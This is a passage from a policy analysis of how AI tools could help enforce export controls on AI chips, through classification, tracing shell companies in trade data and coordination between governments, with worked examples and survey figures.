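The claim about checking is also too strong. If a model classifies the server under 4A090.a because its chips exceed 4,800, an official can confirm this in minutes with a datasheet and one paragraph of the rules. If the model finds that no entry applies, the official has to rule out the rest of the list, which could take as long as classifying the server without the model. Checking the model's answer can therefore save time on items it classifies as controlled, but not on items it classifies as uncontrolled,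 where a mistake lets a dangerous item be exported.

IAPS recommends that BIS run a pilot with tools it already has. ChatGPT Enterprise, for example, meets the government's FedRAMP Moderate security standard, which IAPS considers suitable for licence information. The pilot would measure accuracy, find the most common errors and look for other uses. IAPS also recommends a proper benchmark that uses manufacturers' datasheets and end-use letters as inputs, includes many unusual items, and tests models at different prices from several companies. US federal policy would ordinarily treat export control classification as a high-impact use of AI and impose extra requirements, but pilots can get an exemption.

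### South Korea's nuclear export systems

South Korea has much longer experience, though with older technology and a narrower set of products. In 2009 it won contracts to build four power reactors in the United Arab Emirates and a research reactor in Jordan. *Learning from South Korea* (Stanley-Lockman, 2018) reports that the country's export control agencies were not equipped for exports on this scale. A nuclear plant comes with thousands of documents, and a drawing or manual can itself be controlled technology.

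The Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control (KINAC) reviews nuclear exports. *Conceptual Design on the System Architecture of Intellectual Export Control System(IXCS)* (Jeong, Yang and colleagues, 2013) describes its staff's plan for a system with 15 databases and nine subsystems. The staff complained that the criteria were ambiguous, so a reviewer could be unsure whether a particular plant's chemical and volume control system, which manages the reactor's cooling water, was a controlled item.

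The first tools compared documents with past cases. *The Role of Text Mining in Export Control* (Tae, Son and Shin, 2015) describes software that gives more weight to words that are frequent in one document but rare elsewhere. It ranks earlier documents by how similar their weighted words are to those of the new one, and suggests three of 24 categories of plant system. This version could not read images, although a drawing with dimensions can be the most sensitive part of a file. It also treated English and Korean words with the same meaning as unrelated, and was poor at matching a short document with a very long report that contained the same material.

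By 2017 KINAC had added a neural network that compared images and an "expert system", a program that takes reviewers through fixed steps based on interviews with experienced colleagues. Yang, Yoon and Shin (2017), in *Study on Efficiency Improvement of Strategic Item Classification Through Intelligent System*, reported that the system could search 16,000 documents by content in about three minutes and cut the time for writing review reports by at least 30%. Another part searched about 43,000 files and web publications within five minutes to check whether information was already public, which would exempt it from control.

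These figures come from the institute that built the system, and they measure speed. Yang and colleagues also claim that the system made classifications more consistent, but they give no number for this and no error rate. Consistency with past cases doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a reviewer who follows a wrong precedent repeats the mistake. Tae and colleagues seem to have understood this, since they insisted that a reviewer's opinion take priority over the system's.

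Stanley-Lockman argued that a similar US system could be more accurate because the United States has more records. That is plausible for nuclear equipment, where the relevant lists change slowly, but less convincing for AI chips. BIS has repeatedly rewritten the chip entries since 2022, so a classification that was correct then may be wrong today.

### Would it shorten the wait for a licence?

IAPS hopes that automating classification would let BIS process licences faster. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports a survey of US technology exporters between January and March 2026. Of those that answered the question, 56% said their licence reviews took more than 180 days on average, and only 22% reported averages within the legal limit of 90 days. BIS's own average in fiscal 2023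 was 38 days.

CSIS received only 31 substantive responses, mostly from large semiconductor firms reached through trade associations. Firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, and the 2023 average covers all kinds of exports. Still, the gap is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

Classification probably accounts for only a small part of licensing delays. BIS has nine days for its initial review, and other agencies then have 30 days to make a recommendation. Software that did the initial review instantly would save nine days on paper. Several firms told CSIS that applications for China appeared to be stuck at the final stage, waiting for policy guidance from BIS's leadership. A language model cannot speed up a decision that officials are deliberately delaying. Firms that listed China as a primary market reported a median review of 210 days,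 compared with 135 days for the others, but the groups had only 20 and seven firms.

Language models could help more with another complaint, that BIS lacks staff who understand semiconductors. They might also take over some paperwork. *令和6年度重要技術総合管理事業(国際約束の履行等に係る貿易管理等におけるAI技術効果検証調査)* (2025), by NTT DATA Institute of Management Consulting, describes a trial of this that Japan's trade ministry commissioned. A generative AI model performed 455 routine checks on applications, such as whether the company name on a form matched the name on an attached contract.

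In total, across the seven types of application, the model gave the right answer in 226 of 243 comparisons between two fields (93%), but it copied only 404 of 656 fields exactly as printed (62%). The copying test was strict, and writing out an abbreviation counted as a failure, but some errors were serious. The model misread characters in company names and confused the digit 1 with the letter I.

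In some cases the model misread both documents in the same way and then correctly reported that its two wrong readings matched. The consultants took 12 comparisons that had passed despite misread fields and had the model read each document separately before comparing them. The share it judged to match fell from 100% to 42%, which the consultants consider closer to reality. These errors did not show in the first score, and they matter a great deal in licensing because a small difference between two company names may be the only warning sign.

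### The cost of each mistake

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake. If it labels a controlled item uncontrolled, the item may leave without a licence and nobody can reliably get it back. If it labels an uncontrolled item controlled, the exporter applies for a licence it doesn't need and waits. The second mistake is not trivial, since 54% of respondents in the CSIS survey said they had lost business because of licensing delays.

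If a model can estimate the probability that an item is controlled, the two costs determine when to send it to a human. An official should review the item if

probability that it is controlled > cost of a needless review ÷ (cost of a needless review + cost of a wrong release)

If a wrong release is 50 times as bad as a needless review, an item should go to review when the model's probability that it is controlled exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. This threshold works only if the model's probabilities are accurate, and nobody has shown this for export controls.

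A cautious threshold also produces a lot of extra work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 items are controlled, and that a model catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 590 items, of which only 95 are controlled, and still releases five controlled items. Officials would also hear more about wrongly flagged items than about missed ones, because exporters will complain when a harmless product is held up but may never find out that a controlled one went through. Complaints would push the designers towards a more lenient system unless they also audited a sample of the releases.

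For AI chips, the risk of a wrong release lies mostly in unusual products, since everyone in the trade knows how to classify an H100. A perfect classifier would have found that the servers in the Super Micro case needed a licence for China, but the alleged conspirators hid the destination, which a classifier can't determine from a technical description. A smuggler can also defeat a classifier by lying about the product.

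### Who is responsible for a machine's mistake

An exporter generally remains responsible when it relies on software to classify its products. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew it was breaking the rules. The hard drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 over its sales to the Chinese company Huawei. Fenwick's *BIS Report Highlights Increased U.S. Export Controls Enforcement* lists it as an example of companies that mistakenly believed US rules did not reach them. *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Edwards, 2026) reports that BIS has also penalised highly technical failings, such as errors in calculating how much US content a foreign product contains. An exporter whose software misclassified a product would be in much the same position. It might recover money from the software company under their contract, but it would still owe the penalty.

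South Korean law also places the duty on the exporter. Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026) explains that exporters must obtain a licence before they ship controlled items. The country's online self-classification service follows the same principle. Exporters run a keyword search, answer a series of questions and then register a certificate of their own finding, according to 무역안보관리원's *자가판정 시스템 이용 매뉴얼* (2026).

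Responsibility is harder to assign when the government's own model makes the mistake. An exporter that described its product truthfully and relied on an official classification would presumably have a strong defence, and the agency would have to answer for the error. For this case, Stanley-Lockman proposes that a named person sign off at set points, so that someone remains accountable. That helps only if the person has time to check, which brings back the labour the software was meant to save.

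Exporters may turn to language models whether or not BIS does. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, November 2026) describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. A small firm that can't get guidance from BIS has a reason to ask a chatbot.

### Would a shared classifier make states agree?

If several governments used the same classifier, they might treat the same product alike, and exporters would then gain less by moving a sale to a more lenient country. This argument depends on several premises, each of which has a weakness.

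Using a shared classifier assumes that governments apply the same text, and it cannot remove differences between their lists. Many governments do apply the same text for most entries. The UK government's *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025) marks entries that come from international regimes with a letter, such as W for Wassenaar. But each state adopts changes on its own schedule. South Korea proposed an update to match the regimes in July 2026, according to BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026). The AI chip entry, 3A090, is an American addition that Wassenaar members never agreed on.

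The argument also assumes that people interpret the same text differently. The Korean papers support this for reviewers within one institute, but they don't show how often two governments disagree about the same product. That rate would determine how much disagreement a shared classifier could remove.

Governments using the same model may still get different answers. In the Japanese trial, answers sometimes changed between runs even at the setting meant to make them repeatable. The consultants suggested running the model several times and taking the majority answer, which costs more. Governments would also give the model documents in different languages, and Tae and colleagues worried that a document and its translation could be classified differently.

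Officials would then have to follow the model, because national differences return if they often overrule it. But if they rarely overrule it, the human check has little value.

Finally, agreement between countries has to be an improvement, and the objection is that a shared model can repeat the same error in every country. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three countries each wrongly release a certain kind of item 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 27%, and the chance that all three do is 0.1%. If they always follow one shared classifier with the same 10% error rate, both chances are 10%.

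Whether a shared classifier is better depends on the trade. If a buyer can choose among three countries that make the same product, one lenient country is enough, so the shared classifier reduces the risk that the product gets through from 27% to 10%. If the product has to pass through three countries in turn, each can catch it, and the shared classifier raises the risk from 0.1% to 10%. An AI server that goes from Taiwan through Singapore to Malaysia is closer to the second case. A smuggler with access to the shared model could also try different descriptions until one passed, then use it everywhere.

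With a shared model, one correction fixes an error in every country, but somebody has to notice the error first. Two governments with separate classifiers could notice an error when their answers disagreed. Governments might therefore do better to classify the same products separately, compare their answers, and have their experts concentrate on the items where the answers differ.

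## Finding concealed buyers and routes in trade data

An official who has correctly classified an AI server still doesn't know who is buying it or where it will end up. Smugglers hide both behind companies that exist mainly on paper. The evidence against such a company is scattered across company registers, customs declarations and freight bookings in several countries. AI programs can link those records and pick out the ones an investigator should read.

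In an invented example, a Malaysian private company called Pasir Lima Systems is set up in January. In February it orders 400 AI servers, worth $100 million, from a builder in Taiwan, supposedly for a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. Its real owner is Ninth Harbour Technology, a Shenzhen firm that could not get a US licence for the servers. They reach Malaysia in late March and leave for Hong Kong in early April. Former officials interviewed for CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* (2022) thought that the Russian and Chinese militaries could sometimes set up a shell company in days, while uncovering one could take years.

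### Deciding that two records name the same firm

Pasir Lima appears in the server builder's order book under its full name, in a customs declaration as "PASIR LIMA SYS. BERHAD", and in a freight forwarder's booking under a Chinese name. Entity resolution means deciding which records refer to the same firm. A program first standardises the entries by expanding abbreviations, stripping endings such as "Sdn Bhd", putting phone numbers into one format and converting Chinese characters to Latin letters. A million records form about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare, so the program compares only records that share something, such as a phone number or a director.

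It then scores each pair. A common method starts with the odds that two random records name the same firm and multiplies them by one ratio for each field that agrees:

ratio for a field = how often records of one firm agree on it ÷ how often records of different firms agree on it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting odds that two records belong to the same firm are one to a million. Two records of the same firm share a phone number 60% of the time, and two records of different firms do so once in 100,000, so a shared number multiplies the odds by 60,000. A similar name might multiply them by 800 and the same city by 9.5. Together, the three matches raise the odds to 456 to 1, a probability of 99.8%.

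Most of the evidence here comes from the phone number, which can mislead. Agents who set up companies often register many clients under their own address and number. If Pasir Lima's number belongs to an agent with so many clients that one in a hundred unrelated pairs of local firms shares it, the ratio falls from 60,000 to 60 and the probability to 31%. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the fields are independent. An agent's clients may share a phone number, an address and a company secretary, and a program that multiplies all three ratios then counts the same evidence three times.

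Merging an honest firm's records with a smuggler's by mistake gives the firm the smuggler's history, and a smuggler can start again with a clean record if the system fails to link their old and new records. Misread company names, like those in the Japanese trial of licence paperwork, can cause these missed links.

### Following ownership upwards

An ownership graph stores companies and people as points and the relations between them, such as "owns 60% of" or "is a director of", as lines. Duplicate records have to be merged first, because listing Pasir Lima as three companies would break the chain of relations that runs through it.

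Licence rules for AI chips depend on the ultimate parent, so a screening program should follow control from one company to the next. Suppose Ninth Harbour owns 60% of a Hong Kong holding company, which owns 60% of Pasir Lima. Ninth Harbour controls Pasir Lima, because it can outvote the holding company's other owners and the holding company can outvote Pasir Lima's. A program that multiplied the shares and looked for a majority stake would get 36% and pass the sale.

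A careful owner can avoid leaving such a chain. Ninth Harbour could pay a Malaysian resident to hold the shares in his own name, so that the company register shows a local owner. The graph can still connect the two firms through weaker links, such as a shared director or phone number. CSIS gives the example of a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe with the same phone number as a supplier of engines to the Russian military. The two remain separate firms, but the shared number is a good reason to ask questions.

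But if every firm has ten weak links, a search four steps out from Pasir Lima can reach 10,000 firms, and a similar search from many honest traders would also reach a restricted company somewhere. A link through four shared addresses is therefore much weaker evidence than one shared director. Kondi's research on the network around Megaspeed had a related limit, because the possible ties did not settle who controls the company.

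### What a seller can check before the sale

The server builder is in a better position than BIS to question Pasir Lima, because it can refuse to sell. Exporters' ordinary know-your-customer checks collect a buyer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements, all of which Pasir Lima could supply.

Avellar and Grunewald propose an enhanced check for high-risk sales, such as orders that don't fit the buyer's business. A month-old company ordering $100 million worth of servers should trigger this check. The seller would collect the names of parent companies, beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or profit from a firm), directors and large shareholders, along with the intended use and the address of the data centre. It would screen them all against the Entity List and several other US lists, probably through a commercial platform such as WireScreen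 that searches corporate filings for hidden links. It would then send BIS a signed form confirming that it had verified the owners and resolved any warning signs.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this check as medium, based on their own judgement rather than a test. A platform with incomplete or outdated data may miss a complex ownership structure, and they suggest that BIS might eventually have to accredit platforms. The check also happens only once, so if Ninth Harbour buys Pasir Lima a month after the sale, the seller's form won't show the new owner. For licensed sales, CSIS had proposed automatically alerting officials when, for example, a Chinese company acquires the customer.

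Exporters also have little commercial reason to check their customers thoroughly. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that accredited auditors review these checks, and that BIS software compare the reports with licences and shipment records to find large customers with no report. A buyer could still avoid being reported by splitting its orders among several shell companies, each below the reporting threshold, unless the software recognised them as one buyer.

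A more basic weakness of list screening is that it can't flag Pasir Lima until somebody lists the firm. According to CSIS, BIS needs weeks or months of work to list a firm once suspicion arises. A former official estimated that thousands of firms belonged on the Entity List but were missing for lack of staff.

### Shipments that do not fit

Ninth Harbour can keep its name off every document, but it still has to move 400 heavy machines. In anomaly detection, a program learns what is normal for each kind of trade from features of past shipments, such as the goods, their value, weight and route, and the age of the buying company. It then scores new shipments by how far they depart from that norm. Pasir Lima would score highly for its first order alone, since few companies import $100 million of goods in their second month.

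Analysts can also write rules to detect a suspected method of evasion. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) describes several for detecting tariff evasion, in which importers send Chinese goods to the United States through another country and declare them as that country's products. The Commerce Department's rule counts goods as transshipped if a product with the same eight-digit customs code came in from China and left for the United States from the same local region in the same quarter. Exiger, a company that sells supply-chain software, looks for similar codes, timing and values, and treats a stay of under 90 days as a sign that no real manufacturing took place there.

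Either rule could be reversed to look for chips going to China. The Commerce rule would miss Pasir Lima's servers because they arrive in March and leave in April, which are in different quarters. Exiger's 90-day limit would catch them if the import and export declarations agree. If Pasir Lima declares the servers as used office equipment on the way out, the codes no longer match. If it also understates their value, only timing and weight can still link the two shipments. Weight is harder to falsify because carriers charge by it.

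The rules also catch lawful trade. A region that both imports Chinese motors and makes its own will meet the Commerce test even if no one relabels any motors. Commerce counted about $67 billion in 2025 for Mexico, India and Vietnam alone, more than the $40 billion Goldman Sachs estimated for all countries using 2023 data. The other estimates in the White House report run up to $303 billion. The White House acknowledges that the estimates use different definitions and are not directly comparable, so the choice of rule matters at least as much as the data.

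Anomalies in national totals are even harder to act on. Lucey, Woodhouse and Curtis report in *Trump signs order to tighten customs enforcement, curb tariff cheats* that China recorded $112 billion more in exports to the United States in 2025 than importers declared to US customs. Fortune (2026) treats the gap as a possible sign that evasion exceeds the government's own estimates. Some of the gap probably doesn't come from evasion, because countries record trade differently, and the total doesn't identify any particular shipment.

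US export filings would also miss some chip shipments, such as Pasir Lima's servers, which go from Taiwan to Malaysia to Hong Kong. To apply any of these rules to those shipments, BIS would need to buy records from commercial data firms or get them from other governments.

### Why most alarms are false and the tool still helps

Suppose smugglers divert 500 of every 1,000,000 shipments. A tool catches 90% of the diverted ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 450 diverted shipments and 9,995 lawful ones, 10,445 in all. The share of flags that are real is

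450 ÷ (450 + 9,995) = 4.3%

So about 96 of every 100 flags are on lawful shipments, even though the tool correctly clears 99% of lawful shipments. This is the base-rate problem. Diversion is so rare in this example that the lawful shipments flagged by mistake far outnumber the diverted shipments flagged correctly.

The tool is still very useful for choosing which shipments to inspect. If BIS picked the shipments for its 1,840 yearly end-use checks at random from the million, it would expect to find about one diverted shipment (0.92). If it picked them at random from the flagged shipments, it would expect to find about 79. This also partly answers the complaint from BIS's leadership that investigators already have more leads than they can handle, because ranking leads, rather than only adding to them, lets the same number of inspectors find more diverted shipments.

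The gain depends mostly on how many lawful shipments the tool flags:

| Lawful shipments wrongly flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are real | Diverted shipments found in 1,840 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,425 | 0.9% | 16 |
| 1% | 10,445 | 4.3% | 79 |
| 0.5% | 5,448 | 8.3% | 152 |
| 0.1% | 1,450 | 31% | 450 |

In the last row, inspectors could check every flagged shipment and have 390 inspections left over. Improving the catch rate does much less at this point. A tool that caught all 500 diverted shipments, with the same 1% rate of false flags, would raise the number found from 79 to 88.

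These figures overstate the tool's benefit. Officials don't choose inspections at random, so the gain over current practice would be smaller than 79 to 1. The calculation also assumes that an inspector always recognises a diverted shipment, but the alleged replicas in the Super Micro case cast doubt on that.

For AI chips, the base rate is probably much higher than one in 2,000. Epoch's middle estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute. Suppose that officials run the same tool only on 10,000 shipments of AI servers to Southeast Asia, and that smugglers divert 200 of them. The tool would flag 180 diverted shipments and 98 lawful ones, so 65% of its flags would be correct. Searching a narrow, risky group of shipments can therefore improve the results more than a better algorithm would.

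### What BIS has, and what it may get

The CSIS study drew on interviews with more than 50 people, including current and former officials. BIS analysts did most of their work with Google searches and Excel. The main trade database held tens of billions of records and was so unreliable that running the same search twice might return different results. One interviewee said that enforcement officers spent 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analysing it.

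CSIS forecast that modest investment could make analysts five to ten times more productive, but did not test this in a trial. If better software reversed the current split of 80% searching and 20% analysing, analysts would spend four times as much time on analysis. To become five to ten times more productive, they would also have to analyse the data faster. The study's funders included Accrete AI, which, judging by its name, may have an interest in the conclusion.

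CSIS asked for $25 million a year for five years to modernise the technology. It also asked for $18.4 million a year and 48 posts in enforcement, because better analysis would identify more companies to inspect and staff already had more leads than they could follow up. BIS's budget has grown since, but in 2026 Avellar and Grunewald still counted outdated technology among the main obstacles to enforcement.

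A House bill, H.R. 4920, would adopt much of the CSIS programme. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation, it would replace BIS's main computer systems with a single one. BIS would also buy more commercial trade data, start using tools for tracing supply chains, and improve enforcement against shell companies tied to countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The bill would authorise $25 million a year for fiscal 2026 to 2029, the annual amount CSIS proposed, but for one year fewer. Congress would still have to provide the money separately, and the first of those four years ended in September 2026. AI and machine learning appear only in a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that does not bind BIS.

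Other countries' export control agencies are not obviously further ahead. Brockmann and Héau (2025), in *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found that few licensing authorities had adopted AI or even shared results from pilots. Customs services and exporters were moving faster, and exporters can already buy software that screens the parties to a sale. The study covers pathogens, toxins and laboratory equipment, where a buyer may be a university or a start-up with no compliance staff. One of its proposals would also apply to chips: a language model trained on an agency's past cases could check whether an applicant's papers resemble earlier forgeries, and an official would make the decision. Brockmann and Héau report no test of this proposal.

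### The customs agency's "detective border"

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has gone further, although its targets are imports and tariffs. On 13 August 2026 the White House announced an AI-enabled "Detective Border" that would combine all three techniques. According to *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (Curtis, 2026), it would compare shipments with their routing histories, check who owns the firms and whether a factory could have made the goods, and look for mismatches between X-ray images and declarations. A September note from the law firm Cooley, *White House Steps Up Trade Fraud Enforcement With AI* (2026), describes the system as still in development.

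After President Trump signed an order on customs enforcement in June, his trade adviser Peter Navarro said officials would soon track every ship and shipment in real time. He predicted that they would recover "tens and tens of billions of dollars" in evaded tariffs, Lucey and colleagues report.

CBP already uses some AI to choose which cargo to examine and to read scans. A CBP official told a House subcommittee that the software reduces the time staff spend reviewing images, according to FedScoop's *CBP advancing use of scanning tech as ICE pulls some staffers away*. The agency was then scanning 37% of commercial vehicles and 13% of passenger vehicles. These figures don't show how often the software is right.

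In the White House's one before-and-after comparison, CBP identified 323,677 already-released shipments with discrepancies in the 526 days after the January 2025 inauguration, up 245% from 93,744 in the 526 days before. The amounts it assessed rose from $9.6 billion to $25.8 billion, though the average per shipment fell from about $102,000 to $80,000. The White House does not credit AI with the increase, and doing so would be hard because tariffs rose sharply in the same period, giving importers more duty to evade and officials more reason to look. CBP also found these discrepancies after the goods had entered the country. That is acceptable when the remedy is a bill for unpaid duty, but a bill cannot recover a server that has already reached Shenzhen. The White House writes that nobody can yet rigorously measure the net effect of its policies on transshipment.

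Success with a customs tool would not show that the same approach can find diverted chips, because CBP sees every declared import into the United States and can hold the goods at the port. BIS has neither advantage when a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia.

### Too few confirmed cases to learn from

The example assumed a 90% catch rate, but the real rate would be hard to measure because officials would need known diverted shipments to test against, and there are very few for AI chips. Epoch's list for 2024 and 2025 has twelve cases, some of them only alleged. If a tool flagged eleven of the twelve, its measured catch rate would be 92%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 62% to nearly 100%.

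The known cases are also unusual because they include only smugglers who were caught. A model trained on them learns the patterns of careless or unlucky smugglers and may give careful ones low scores. If inspectors then check only the shipments it flags, every new confirmed case will resemble the old ones, and the model will appear to improve while still missing the same smugglers.

The usual remedy is to inspect some unflagged shipments at random, but diverted shipments can be too rare for this to find many. If BIS used a tenth of its checks, 184, for random visits among the million shipments, it would expect to find 0.09 diverted shipments a year, or about one every eleven years. It would expect to find nearly four a year if it used the same 184 checks on the 10,000 risky server shipments, which is enough to learn something over time.

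Labels for lawful shipments are unreliable too. If an inspector records a replica as a working server, the training data will list a diverted shipment as lawful. Brockmann and Héau add that the law may limit an agency's use of old licence applications as training data, that security rules restrict which tools it can run, and that different agencies' systems often cannot exchange data.

### Firms that a tool flags by mistake

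In the example, the tool wrongly flags 9,995 lawful shipments, and the harm to their owners depends on what happens after a flag. If the flag moves a file up an investigator's list, the owner may never notice. If it stops the shipment until someone clears it, and BIS clears 1,840 a year, the queue would take more than five years to empty. Officials can reasonably use a tool whose flags are correct 4.3% of the time to choose inspections, but not to block sales.

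Private sellers may not make that distinction. A server builder loses one sale by turning away a small Malaysian customer but risks a very large fine by selling to a smuggler. If its screening software flags Pasir Lima's neighbour, a real company that happens to use the same agent, the builder has good reason to drop that customer without asking further, and the customer may never learn why.

After the first Trump tariffs, many businesses, often Chinese-owned, built factories in Vietnam and Cambodia. Curtis notes that it is unclear how much of this shift is illicit. A model that treats Chinese ownership or a new factory as suspicious in itself would flag much of the lawful investment. Ownership matters under the chip rules, but a director's nationality or surname is very weak evidence of who controls a company.

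A firm can contest a flag only if it can find out what the flag is based on. An AI specialist whom CSIS interviewed described systems that keep a trail to the source records so that investigators can justify the result. For Pasir Lima's neighbour, the trail would lead to a single shared phone number, and a phone call could resolve the matter. But full openness would help smugglers. CSIS left out details of BIS's data sources at officials' request because evasion networks had changed their behaviour after earlier disclosures.

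### When evaders use AI

Forgery in this trade predates AI. Brockmann and Héau describe front companies and tampered end-use certificates, including some with the clause forbidding re-export removed. Generative AI makes convincing paperwork easier to produce. Pasir Lima could use it to create a website, correspondence and a business plan for its data centre in an afternoon, all consistent and in good English. Investigators who relied on clumsy documents to spot shell companies would lose that clue.

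Brockmann and Héau warn that evaders could also use AI to counter an agency's own systems, for instance by describing an item so that a classifier passes it. Avellar and Grunewald worry that, in a live video inspection, a synthetic feed could show inspectors a compliant data centre that does not exist. They suggest defences such as an encrypted connection that the auditor controls and unpredictable requests, like asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

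Brockmann and Héau also discuss a shared digital ledger for end-use certificates, which would record who signed each one and any later changes. The ledger would expose a deleted clause, but it would not stop Pasir Lima from signing a false certificate in its own name. A similar ledger for shipping companies, TradeLens, failed for lack of industry support.

Forged papers are easiest to expose by checking them against records the forger doesn't control. Pasir Lima can write its own business plan, but the carrier holds the freight weights, the bank holds the payments, and the electricity company knows whether a building in Johor draws enough power for 400 servers. Malaysian firms and agencies hold most of these records, and BIS cannot simply demand them.

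## Coordination between governments: what AI can and cannot supply

BIS depends on other governments for records like these and for most of what it wants done outside the United States. To coordinate export controls, governments have to agree on which goods to control, license those goods in similar ways, share what they know about buyers and shipments, and act when someone breaks the rules. Any of these four tasks can fail because officials lack information or capacity (staff, money or skills), or because their governments want different things. AI tools can give officials information and some capacity, but they can't make two governments want the same thing.

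### Agreeing the list

The Wassenaar Arrangement changes its common lists only by consensus, so any member can block a new entry. Russia is a member, and many other members have restricted technology exports to Russia since 2022. In January 2024 the European Commission cited reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026).

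EU member states avoided this by accepting commitments outside the consensus process. In 2025 the EU added its own entries, including one for chips with a total processing performance of at least 6,000. In November 2026 it extended them to data-centre chips with a total processing performance between 1,600 and 6,000 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

The American and European export control lists still differ. A data-centre chip with a total processing performance of 5,000 and a performance density of 4 falls under the US entry 3A090.a, which starts at 4,800, but meets neither EU threshold. A language model could find that gap in seconds by comparing the two texts. This would help a committee that wanted to close the gap, but it would not change the vote of a member that opposed closing it.

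Consensus rules cause the same problem in related talks. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a November 2026 conference in Geneva on conventional weapons failed to open treaty negotiations on AI weapons because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The delegates had plenty of information about AI weapons and each other's positions.

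### Licensing alike

Governments that have agreed on a control list can still interpret it differently. The Wassenaar Arrangement controls some software only if a developer "specially designed or modified" it for a controlled item. Suppose a company fine-tunes a general image-recognition model on footage from a customer's military drones. One licensing office might call the result specially designed, while another might call it a general product with a new customer. In a background paper for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann writes that states differ in how strictly they interpret this phrase, and that many are unclear about how the rules apply to AI.

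Part of this problem is that exporters and other governments often don't know how a state interprets the phrase. Brockmann suggests that states publish guidance. If they also shared summaries of past decisions, a language model could look for similar products that two countries had treated differently. Governments could compare the answers of separate classifiers in much the same way.

Other differences are deliberate, such as the one over servicing chipmaking machines, which both sides know about. American companies such as Applied Materials may not service their machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so, even for machines the companies can no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

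The MATCH Act is a bill in the US Congress that would pressure allies to match American export controls. As introduced in April 2026, it gave them 150 days to do so, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would give American officials 240 days to negotiate, with one possible extension of 60 days. The officials would then have to either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had matching controls or name those that did not. The Commerce Department would have to impose American controls directly on machines from the named countries.

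The House text covers any foreign item that the US can bring under its regulations, including one with any controlled American content. It also covers items containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology, which could include almost any modern machine. If an ally then adopted matching rules, officials could lift the American controls. If the ally later weakened its rules, including through its licensing decisions, officials would have to restore the controls within 60 days.

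The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval of the Act on 22 April. By July the Act was on its way into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* reports that congressional leaders cleared the Act for the final version in early December, and that negotiators softened its ban on servicing to a requirement for US permission. Congress had not yet voted on the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

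The Dutch government objects because it considers export controls a national decision and prefers to judge licences case by case. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*, 2026). A lot of money is also at stake. China accounted for a third of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, and the company's finance chief estimated that a full ban on servicing there could cut revenue by 14 to 15% (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). China's share fell to 19% in the first nine months of 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, 2026).

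The two governments also disagree about facts. Brian Mast, who chairs the House committee, said that without these tools China probably couldn't make its own advanced chips for years. The Dutch fear that a ban would push China to build its own tools sooner. The Hindustan Times cites an estimate in support of the Dutch view, by the broker Bernstein, that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Better analysis, with or without AI, might narrow this part of the dispute. But even if the Dutch accepted Mast's forecast, ASML would still lose the sales.

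Information has sometimes helped change a government's decision. During Trump's first term, American officials showed the Dutch government an intelligence assessment about the planned sale to China of one of ASML's most advanced machines. The export licence lapsed and ASML never shipped the machine, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece that argues for leaving such matters to negotiation. The US secretary of state also pressed the Dutch government, so it is hard to tell whether the assessment or the pressure mattered more.

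### Sharing information

Malaysia is an example of how a lack of information and a lack of capacity can go together. In July 2025 its government moved to require permits for trade in high-end American AI chips. A permit requirement gives Malaysian officials a rule of their own to enforce and creates a new record. In the example of the invented front company Pasir Lima Systems, somebody would have to apply for a permit before the 400 servers could lawfully leave for Hong Kong.

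Pasir Lima would not apply for a permit, and would again declare the servers as used office equipment. The permit records would still help indirectly. If Malaysia's import records show 400 servers arriving, nobody has a permit to export them, and the data centre in Johor is empty, officials have good reason to investigate.

To do this, Malaysia needs people who can trace owners and inspect data centres. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to help (Office of Senator Cotton, 2025). He proposed that American officials share guidance and information so that Malaysia could screen foreign investors and find the real owners of its many new data-centre companies. He also suggested faster customs clearance for chips with anti-diversion features. AI tools seem best suited to work like tracing owners, because linking company records takes a lot of staff time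 and Malaysia holds many of the records.

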